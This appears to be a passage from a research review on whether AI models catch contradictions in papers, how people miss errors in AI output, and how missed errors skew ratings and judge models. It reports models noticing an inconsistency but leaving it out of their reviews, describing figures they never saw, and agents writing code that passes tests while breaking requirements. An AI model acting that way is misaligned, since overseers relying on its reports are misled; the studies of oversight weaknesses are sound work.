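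A reversed trend can contradict a table without any mismatched digits. For example, a paper might say that accuracy falls as a network gets deeper, while its tables show accuracy rising. To catch this, a model has to find the right column, read several values and work out whether they rise or fall.

The model that Fang and colleagues trained also made mistakes with tables. It keeps a log of a paper's claims and marks each one as supported, weak or invalid as it reads. The researchers examined altered results that the model had missed and found that in about half the cases it hadn't checked the changed value against the corresponding table or figure. In one case, they had changed a table entry so that the paper's method no longer beat its rival, but the model still marked the claimed improvement as supported. In a separate check of 172 log entries, 13 percent misrepresented the paper, sometimes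 because the model had read a number from the wrong row or column.

GPT-5.5 did much better in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, but it too had trouble with small changes. One model wrote the errors, and a second kept only those that conflicted with something specific in the paper or were obvious flaws in method. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the papers either whole or passage by passage.

| Planted error | Whole paper at once | Passage by passage |
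|---|---|---|
| Faulty experiment or misinterpreted result | 67% | 85% |
| False claim | 67% | 83% |
| Faulty reasoning in a proof | 60% | 70% |
| Changed sign, index or number in an equation | 46% | 47% |

Four cheaper models seem to show a different pattern, detecting changes in equations more often than false claims, but the published figures for them are inconsistent. Reviewing passage by passage, these models caught between 48.5 and 68.3 percent of each of seven kinds of error but only 45.4 percent overall. An overall rate can't be lower than all the rates it combines. The catches in the seven groups add up to the stated total of 4,214, but the opportunities to catch an error add up to 8,315 instead of 9,285. About 970 misses seem to be left out of the breakdown, so at least some of its rates are too high.

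In ContraDoc's shorter and less technical documents, contradictions involving numbers were among the easier ones to catch. GPT-6 Sol caught 90 percent of contradictions involving a number or a negation, 71 percent of those involving other content, and 40 percent of those involving a perspective or an emotion. A changed number in a news article is probably easier to notice than a changed subscript in a proof.

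### Asking models to cross-check

Alharbi also tested a verification prompt, which added one sentence telling the models to check the numbers in the abstract against the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and confirm that references to figures and tables matched their content. The detection rate rose from 12.1 to 22.2 percent, so the models were able to find some of the errors they had missed, but hadn't made the necessary checks in an ordinary review. Even with the added sentence, they missed 78 percent of the errors, many of which the comparisons it described would have revealed.

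Both models caught fewer errors in an ordinary review when they received a paper's figures along with its text. When they received only the text, they described figures they hadn't seen in half of their reviews. Both models also gave average scores of at least 7 out of 10 to papers that human reviewers had scored 3.4 on average. The models were generally uncritical in ordinary reviews, which may partly explain why they caught so few errors.

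Nguyen and colleagues tested a method in which the model checks a paper one passage at a time. For each passage, the model gets the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the paper's definitions, equations and claims. It then works through a list of checks, such as whether a value matches what the tables imply and whether a symbol still has its original meaning. With GPT-5.5, the method caught 71.6 percent of the errors, compared with 59.8 percent when the model got the whole paper and a general request to list its problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model, improved from 31 to 56 percent.

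The method changes the instructions, the amount of text the model handles at a time and the number of comments it makes, so the improvement can't be credited to the checks alone. The method also didn't help on the three mathematics papers, where GPT-5.5 caught 79 percent of the errors when it read the whole paper at once and 62 percent when it read passage by passage.

Litvak's first attempt at a benchmark suggests that plain errors may no longer be hard for leading models to find. The models found the simple errors he planted so easily that the results didn't distinguish one system from another. He then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting information, such as a statistical transformation that the analysis required and the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. The 71 percent therefore describes errors that he had deliberately made harder to find, many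 of which weren't contradictions.

He gives no detection rates for the first round, so it is only weak evidence about contradictions. GPT-5.5 also did well on numerical errors in astrophysics papers, catching 80 percent when Zubeldia and colleagues gave it detailed instructions, but it caught only 47 percent of changed equations. Leading models that are asked to look probably catch most plain contradictions in ordinary prose, but they still miss small changes in technical notation.

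### Contradictions that models notice but don't report

A model can detect a contradiction and still leave it out of its review. Fang and colleagues trained a model that keeps a log, which let them compare what it detected with what it reported. They sampled 50 cases in which they had altered a paper's conclusion and the model's review didn't mention the error. In 44 percent of these cases, the inconsistency was in the log, but the review covered other weaknesses in the paper instead.

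The model's reviews mentioned 27 percent of the altered conclusions. If the sample is typical, the model also detected 44 percent of the remaining conclusions but left them out of its reviews, which adds another 32 percent of the total. It would then have detected nearly six in ten, more than twice as many as it reported.

Writing short reviews also limits how many errors a system can report. Reviewer3, a commercial service, makes only a few high-priority comments on each paper. It caught 26.5 percent of the planted errors in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, where papers typically had 46 each. The researchers note that such a system is meant to identify the most important problems, so this figure may not reflect its full value to an author.

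In Litvak's test too, the systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors.

| System | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 60 | 421 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 52 | 227 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

GPT-5.5 caught 19 more errors than Claude Opus 4.8 but made more than twice as many comments, so the gap may partly reflect how much each model reported. All the systems together caught 93 errors, more than any single system did, because they didn't all miss the same ones.

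### Newer models and written reasoning

Written reasoning made little difference to Litvak's results, although it made a large difference in the tests with sums, maps and self-correction. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 caught five more errors and GPT-5.4 caught four fewer. Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors. Reasoning may matter less here because a model can't detect a deleted sentence by redoing a calculation, and because it may still not report problems it has found.

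The other studies provide little evidence about reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues ran all six of their models with reasoning switched off. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Sol for a verdict and a probability without an explanation. The model took about two seconds per item, which leaves little time to reason.

Under those conditions, GPT-6 Sol detected 69 percent of ContraDoc's contradictions and raised false alarms on 13 percent of the clean documents. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had similar rates of 67 and 14 percent after Tan and colleagues had it review its first verdict. The prompts differed, but the comparison suggests that a newer model isn't necessarily much better at this task if it has to answer at once.

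ContraDoc creates some contradictions by inserting a new sentence and others by replacing an existing one. GPT-6 Sol caught 93 percent of the inserted contradictions and 53 percent of the replacements. An inserted sentence leaves the original statement in the document, so the model can compare the two. A replacement removes the original, so the model has to find a conflict with the rest of the document, which may contain only an indirect hint.

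GPT-6 Sol's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested it on five kinds of error, including contradictions within a text. On average, it gave a probability of at least 90 percent for 88 percent of its verdicts, including 69 percent of the mistaken ones. Glenberg's students were similarly sure that they had understood texts whose contradictions they had missed.

None of these studies tested the strongest public models of late 2026. Litvak ran his last models in June, and Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large are now well out of date. The low detection rates in particular shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

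### False alarms

Of the tests in the table at the start of this section, only the one with ContraDoc measured false alarms. The others either used no clean papers or didn't check whether comments on anything besides the planted errors were correct. A paper may contain real errors that nobody planted, so only an expert who reads an unaltered passage can tell whether a comment on it is right.

Alharbi tested his verification prompt only on papers with planted errors, so we can't tell why the detection rate doubled. The prompt may have made the models better at spotting contradictions, or it may have made them more likely to object to anything, as printing a word in capitals did for people answering the Moses question.

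Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence about false alarms from a public website where Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed people's papers passage by passage. Users disliked 283 comments, and a judge model classified 109 of these as objections to something that wasn't a problem. But users voted on only 2.5 percent of the 27,587 comments, so the share of false alarms among all the comments is unknown.

### Judge models as scorers

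Reading thousands of reviews by hand would take too long, so most of these studies used a judge model to check whether a review had caught the planted error. Teo and colleagues measured how often their judge, OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3, made mistakes. For reviews of unaltered papers, which couldn't have caught the planted contradictions, o3 correctly classified 99.9 percent as misses. They also identified by hand 50 reviews that had caught the contradiction, and o3 correctly classified 86.8 percent of these.

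When o3, the judge, overlooks contradictions that a reviewing system caught, the system looks worse than it is. If o3 overlooked 13 percent of them, a measured rate of 70 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 81 percent. The real correction is probably smaller, because several of the four pooled reviews may have caught the same contradiction, giving o3 more than one chance to recognize it.

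Weaker judges also made the opposite mistake. In one case, notes on an unaltered paper disputed the paper's claim that its algorithms cost nothing extra. The judge model o4-mini sometimes counted this as catching the planted contradiction about cost, although disagreeing with a claim isn't the same as noticing that the paper contradicts itself.

The studies also differ in what counts as finding a contradiction. Nguyen and colleagues required a comment to quote the altered passage before the judge would consider it. A reviewer who quoted only the statement it contradicted would get no credit, even with a correct explanation. Liu and colleagues needed no judge, because GPT-6 Sol only had to answer yes or no. But a model can answer yes for the wrong reason, as GPT-4o apparently did when it failed to quote the planted sentence.

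Some models had several roles in the same study. In Alharbi's study, Pixtral-Large proposed the planted errors, reviewed the papers and then judged the reviews, including its own. The reviews were anonymous when it judged them, and Alharbi agreed with 92 percent of a sample of 63 verdicts. Still, the errors it proposed may have been easier for it to catch, which could explain part of its lead over Qwen2.5-VL. Litvak checked only a few of his judge's verdicts by hand.

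### Planted and natural errors

Teo and colleagues also tested their system on natural errors, using 211 papers that authors had withdrawn from a public archive with a note explaining why. It reported a problem similar to the one in the note for 26 percent of the papers, and the exact problem for 16 percent. The next best systems scored 18 and 9 percent.

These rates are far below the 70 percent for planted contradictions in main claims, but the tests differ in more than whether the errors were planted. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was designed for AI papers. Many of their errors were probably flaws in a proof rather than contradictions between two statements. Some notes were too vague to match. One said only that a lemma was flawed, and although the review had questioned the same lemma, the judge didn't accept this as an exact match.

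Planted errors are also not always real errors. When one of Nguyen's colleagues checked 40 of the team's planted errors by hand, 33 were clearly errors, two were not, and five were ambiguous. Nguyen and colleagues add that a model may plant the kinds of mistakes that other models easily notice. If so, detection rates would overstate how often models find the errors that human experts care about most.

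## How well do people catch errors in AI output?

A person who checks a model's work is the usual safeguard against contradictions that the model writes or overlooks. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, can make this check fail in two ways. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) explains that people may accept something false that the machine produced, or fail to notice a problem that it missed.

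*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct readings from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

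The radiologists had to compare each suggestion with an image. Most experiments on AI output also have the reviewer check it against something outside the output, such as a website or a list of requirements. Few have measured how often people notice that an AI's text contradicts itself.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan, Lombrozo and colleagues asked people to think aloud while answering factual questions with the help of ChatGPT. They report that participants took inconsistent statements in an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable. The study shows how people react to contradictions they notice, but not how many they overlook.

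### A grade that contradicts its own marks

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each teacher a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer correct or incorrect, and a grade of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the grade should have been 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it should have been 2. Teachers didn't need to know the subject to work out that the grade contradicted the list.

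The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the grade, and the others that an AI system had. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the exercise deserved. The table shows how far, on average, these grades were from the correct one.

| Version | Correct grade | Distance, "colleague" label | Distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
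| Lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off, so many teachers evidently didn't correct the whole error, regardless of who had supposedly made it. In the lenient version, some may have been deliberately generous, since several wrote that they consider illness or learning difficulties when they grade. But generosity can't explain why teachers left harsh grades too low.

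After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label made the gap 22 percent larger in the harsh version. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 14 percent. In the lenient version, the label made no reliable difference.

It isn't clear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The paper likewise states that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability in the harsh version. But it also reports that teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, which contradicts this. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying a grade they had already chosen. The paper also has smaller inconsistencies, such as an average given as 1.386 in the text and 1.384 in the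 table.

Some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to follow advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which people had written all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it had the AI label.

### Checking a figure against a table

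In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures against a table on the same screen. The table came from a company report on greenhouse gas emissions. Participants read a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" and had to say whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 covers a company's indirect emissions, other than those from the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models.

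| Error in the statement | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A figure from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| A figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

Wrong digits don't match anything in the table, so a simple search exposes them. To catch an error of the last kind, participants had to apply rules printed at the bottom of the screen, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. They also had trouble with a correct figure from BlackBerry, which only 21 percent accepted. Recognizing it as correct required knowing two ways to measure emissions from electricity.

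Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, and this small difference disappeared in the full statistical analysis. Having to enter a correction seems to have made people more reluctant to reject figures, but no worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. The paper's abstract mentions only the extra misses, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

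Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10 percent. The bonus didn't help, though it may have been too small to matter. Money had also hardly helped people with the Moses question. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, so a short run of successes or failures apparently didn't make people more trusting or more suspicious.

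Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong figure and 55 on screens with a correct one. Readers of short stories slow down at a contradiction, but a delay of a fraction of a second would be too small to detect in the time for a whole screen.

Every statement in this experiment carried the AI label, so the results can't show whether people would have checked a colleague's figures more carefully.

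### Where checking stops

A reviewer may let an error through because they never look in the right place, look there but don't recognize it, or recognize it and accept it anyway. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people closely enough to tell many of these cases apart. The participants wrote short programs with an AI agent, which sometimes produced code with a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the automatic tests but broke one of the written requirements. In a billing program, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

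Finding a silent defect also required an outside comparison, because participants had to check the code or its results against the task description. Although they knew that the tests covered only basic functions, they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects.

The researchers logged every message, test and edit, and worked out how far the participants had got in the 43 cases where the defect remained.

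| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't realize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |

In the first three rows, which cover about four in five of the misses, the participant never produced evidence of the defect. Most of these people had done some checking, but their checks couldn't have exposed it. For example, testing the billing program with a cancelled charge would not reveal the defect, but testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund could, because the balance should then be zero. The logs would look the same whether someone silently read the faulty line and saw nothing wrong with it or never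 read it at all.

Participants were confident whether or not they had dealt with the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, much as the students felt they had understood texts when they had missed the contradictions. Time was a better indicator of whether participants had dealt with the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

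A visible failure seemed to make people more alert briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most.

### Looking in the wrong place

Agents that take many steps on a website give users far more to check. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Participants could find most of the errors only by comparing the agent's answer with websites or screenshots.

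In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the log long and repetitive.

The researchers then tested three shorter types of summary for finished tasks. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong with a flow chart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65 percent with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

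People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. But a flow chart mostly shows the agent's plan, and steps in a sensible plan can still fail.

For the last study, the researchers built an interface that combined the log with a linked checklist and highlighted the evidence. Participants judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the plain log for the other four.

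| | Plain log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The paper's averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The two extra correct judgements came from participants objecting to fewer right answers. So the interface helped people find errors faster, but they found no more of them and were more confident when they were wrong. The checklist may have contributed to this false confidence, because it put a green tick beside any requirement described as met in the log, even if the log was wrong.

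Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Readers of the stem-cell paper did almost the reverse. They tended to compare the groups of patients without checking the sums. In both cases, people did check the text, but not the part that contained the error.

### Looking without seeing

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarizes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. Physicians needed medical knowledge or information about the patient to recognize these errors, which were not internal contradictions.

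For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct it adequately. But only 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, which would be seven to nine physicians per draft. So several physicians must have edited a draft but left the error in. They may have changed only the tone, so the figures don't prove that they read the faulty sentence closely. According to Medical Economics, all but one of the physicians sent at least one reply with an error.

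In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience watched 12 teaching videos and scored them on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing, before seeing an AI judge's scores and reasons. The researchers warned the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but didn't tell them that some of its scores were planted errors. To catch the 26 valid planted errors, the reviewers had to compare the AI's scores with the videos.

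The experts clearly disagreed with 44 percent of the planted scores and 10 percent of the sound ones. They caught larger errors more often. On a scale from 1 to 5, they caught 29 percent of the errors when the planted score was two points away from the AI's original score, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four.

The 44 percent figure is harder to interpret than the rate at which people catch errors in sums. The experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the AI's scores, so a score that was two points off could look like a difference of opinion.

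The experts caught 51 percent of the scores that were too generous and 40 percent of those that were too harsh. This fits the Greek teachers' deference to harsh AI grades, but the study had only 26 errors and no scores with a human label for comparison.

### Seeing without acting

There is less evidence that people notice an error and let it pass. Dong and colleagues report that the experts often disagreed with a planted score but rarely changed their own. They revised 21 percent of their ratings when these appeared beside planted scores and 17 percent when they appeared beside sound ones. Leaving a rating unchanged is hardly a failure, because someone who distrusts a bad score should keep their own.

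Some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants noticed a problem with the agent's work but accepted it. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought five was probably good enough. The three people who noticed the estimated ticket price didn't get the right answer either.

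The four programmers who recognized a defect without fixing it may have tried and failed. Beck's participants rejected fewer figures when each rejection meant extra work, so some may have left errors they had noticed unreported. But they also raised fewer false alarms, which suggests that many were unsure and chose the easier answer.

People also sometimes abandon a correct judgement after seeing wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 percent, then reconsidered with advice from an AI. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments. Time pressure didn't make people abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting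 errors larger.

The experiment with the Greek teachers can't show which of the three causes was at work, because nobody asked the teachers whether they noticed that the grade didn't match the marks. The AI label could have led them to skip adding up the marks, or to add them up and still defer to the AI, and they would have entered the same grade either way.

### Do experts and sceptics do better?

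Skill in the task usually helps. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects in Dissanayake's study, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, but the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public switched to an AI's incorrect identification in 9.0 percent of cases, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at the United States Military Academy.

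The type of task may explain part of the difference between experts and others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies (though its breakdown adds up to ten) and none in four. In those four, experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the other studies paid online workers to judge questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers had no stake in the answers, so they had little reason to check carefully.

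Still, expertise protects people only to a limited extent. Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. DHInsights, a health technology news site, reports an experiment in which doctors kept believing that a treatment worked for the patients an AI had picked out, although patients recovered just as often without it. The doctors did no better than lay people had in an earlier study.

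Experts also need to know the specific subject to catch an error in it. All 12 of Dong's experts accepted a biology video that was wrong about when a cell copies its DNA, while the AI judge caught the mistake. One of the experts admitted to not knowing enough to judge.

The AI label had a clear effect on the Greek teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but not on their older, less qualified or less confident colleagues. Goulas and colleagues warn that the estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences between them are uncertain.

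People who are more sceptical of AI tend to miss fewer of its errors. A week before the task, 1,230 of Beck's participants answered questions about their attitude to AI and automation. The more sceptical half judged the emission figures more accurately because they accepted fewer wrong ones, although they also rejected more correct ones. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who followed biased advice more readily were also more inclined to trust AI in health care. These are correlations, so they don't show that making someone more sceptical would make them a better reviewer.

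Too much scepticism can also keep people from benefiting from AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average.

### Searching for errors with an AI's help

An AI can also affect how well people find errors in human work. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper and look for errors in its code and data. Some teams worked without AI, and some could use ChatGPT as they liked. Others had to let ChatGPT lead and were not allowed to read the paper or the code themselves.

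| Team | Major errors found | Minor errors found | Reproduced the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1.70 | 1.00 | 94% |
| People using ChatGPT | 0.74 | 1.40 | 91% |
| ChatGPT in the lead | 0.23 | 0.69 | 37% |

Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as teams that used ChatGPT, but the difference in minor errors could have been due to chance. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's conclusions. Finding one usually meant comparing the code with the data or the paper. For example, the code might handle a variable differently than the paper described.

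Among the assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors. That difference wasn't statistically reliable either, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if the teams had relied on ChatGPT and overlooked the problems it missed (automation bias), though they may still have done so. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, models from 2024, so the gap may be smaller with an assistant that finds more errors.

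## What do missed contradictions do to ratings and training?

People who rate AI output for a developer usually score an answer or pick the better of two, rather than correct the output. The developer uses these ratings to compare and train models. When raters miss a contradiction, they rate the answer as if it were sound.

The amount of damage depends on how often raters miss contradictions, and the measured rates vary widely. People caught under 5 percent of the contradictions in a trial report but 82 percent of wrong digits next to a table. Invented numbers within that range can still show how the damage arises.

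### A worse model can get a better score

Suppose raters read 1,000 reports from each of two models. Model B makes twice as many errors as model A but writes more smoothly, so raters catch fewer of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
| Share of errors that raters catch | 45% | 20% |
| Errors that raters report | 45 (4.5%) | 40 (4%) |
| Errors that raters miss | 55 | 160 |

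Model B looks slightly better in the ratings. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because the observed rates would still be 4.5 and 4 percent with a million reports.

Raters also raise false alarms, so the full formula is:

reported rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the true error rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If raters wrongly object to 5 percent of the sound reports, the reported error rates become 9 percent for model A and 8 percent for model B. The gap widens because model A has more sound reports for raters to wrongly object to.

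Anyone who knows d and f can solve the formula for the true error rate:

e = (reported rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends an equivalent correction for ratings by judge models, with d and f estimated from a sample that people have labelled. If there are no false alarms, the correction gives 4.5 ÷ 0.45 = 10 percent for model A and 4 ÷ 0.20 = 20 percent for model B. But a developer who measures the detection rate only on model A's reports and uses it for both models gets 4 ÷ 0.45 = 8.9 percent for model B, so model B still looks better than model A.

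In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but when two judge models marked the same answers, their raw verdicts scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower than Qwen.

The judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A judge's detection rate minus its false-alarm rate is 0 if it guesses and 1 if it is perfect. By this measure, Mistral Large, one of the judges, scored 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models' results with a single pair of rates made the error larger and put Gemma 33 and 22 points behind. A method that used separately labelled answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead, at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler chose biology as an especially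 bad case. In mathematics, where the two models were practically equal, the raw verdicts were off by only 4 or 5 points.

### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters might catch fewer errors from one model than from another because of how the model writes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, using five models that are now long out of date. They had the models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable.

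Paid online raters then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, and carefully checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Wording | Who checked | Factual errors | Conflicts with the request | Self-contradictions |
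|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Raters | 7.1% | 8.5% | 2.7% |
| Cautious | Researchers | 12.5% | 14.6% | 2.1% |
| No instruction | Raters | 4.3% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| No instruction | Researchers | 20.3% | 15.2% | 1.7% |
| Assertive | Raters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Assertive | Researchers | 24.6% | 19.3% | 1.8% |

The researchers found about twice as many factual errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, but the raters reported less than a third as many in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones. The raters therefore put the two styles in the wrong order, as they did with models A and B. They also got the order wrong for conflicts between an answer and the request, such as a summary that changes a detail of the article.

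Hosking and colleagues report that wording had no significant effect on how many self-contradictions the raters marked, but the experiment had too few contradictions to show whether confident wording hides them. The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only about 50 to 60 answers of each kind, in which case 1.7 percent is a single answer. The small sample also makes the factual error rates uncertain, although the gap between raters and researchers for assertive answers is too large to be due to chance.

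Raters' marks for contradiction may not measure contradiction. As an attention check, the researchers included answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were no more likely than others to contradict themselves, but raters marked them as self-contradictory more often. The raters seem to have judged the answers bad overall and then found faults to match. A good first impression could instead lead raters to overlook contradictions, and a separate group of raters tended to give assertive answers higher scores for overall quality (a correlation of 0.68).

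Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, looked more closely at how raters reach their scores. Three academics evaluated answers from four chatbots in three rounds of 10, 7 and 6 questions. One question was about a trip to Japan in mid-May for someone who wanted to see the cherry blossom. The chatbot LeChat suggested three cherry blossom festivals, then noted at the end that the blossom has usually finished by mid-May. The evaluators rarely reported problems like this and tended to treat extra material as a benefit.

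According to Oliveira and colleagues, the evaluators struggled to detect logical contradictions, and scores stayed mostly positive even when an answer contained one. Evaluators gave credit for length and number of references, and they confused consistency with other criteria, such as whether they agreed with the answer. The researchers didn't count how many contradictions the evaluators missed, and three evaluators from the same research team are too few to generalize from. The paper also contradicts itself about which chatbots were tested. The text names DeepSeek and LeChat, but the overview table lists Claude and Copilot instead.

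### When two reviewers miss the same contradictions

A developer who knows that people miss contradictions can add a second reviewer, such as a judge model. How much this helps depends on how often the model catches contradictions that people miss.

Suppose 1,000 reports each contain one contradiction, and people miss 55 percent of them while the model misses 40 percent. If their misses are independent, the model misses 40 percent of the 550 contradictions that people miss, so 220 get past both. If the model misses only contradictions that people also miss, all 400 of its misses get past both, and human review catches nothing that the model doesn't. In the best case, people and the model never miss the same contradiction, so none get past both.

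Oversight plans that multiply the two miss rates to get 22 percent assume that people and models miss errors independently. That assumption is doubtful because certain cues mislead both. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier research in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both judge models and human judges. It also describes how judge models tend to ignore logical errors in an argument's steps and look only at whether the final result is right. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), arguments written by a language model changed how plausible both people and models found an answer. A persuasive explanation could therefore lead both a person and a model to miss the same error.

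Judge models also favor some styles more strongly than people do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five models chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time, while two people chose it 57 percent of the time on average. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and judge models on pairs that differed in one feature of style, such as length or jargon. When the feature was structure, the models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5 percent of pairs. Across all the features, they disagreed with most human raters 39.4 percent of the time.

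These two tests measure a preference for style when the content is about the same, so they don't show that a judge would choose a well-formatted answer over a correct one. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarizes evidence for that from older research by Wu and Aji, in which judge models preferred eloquent but less accurate answers.

Better judges have weaker biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested whether judges change their verdict when two answers swap places. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, did so in 32 percent of cases, while more capable models from MiniMax did so in 12 to 15 percent. The study also found that a majority vote among several judges is less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent, and that using models from different companies isn't enough to make the errors independent.

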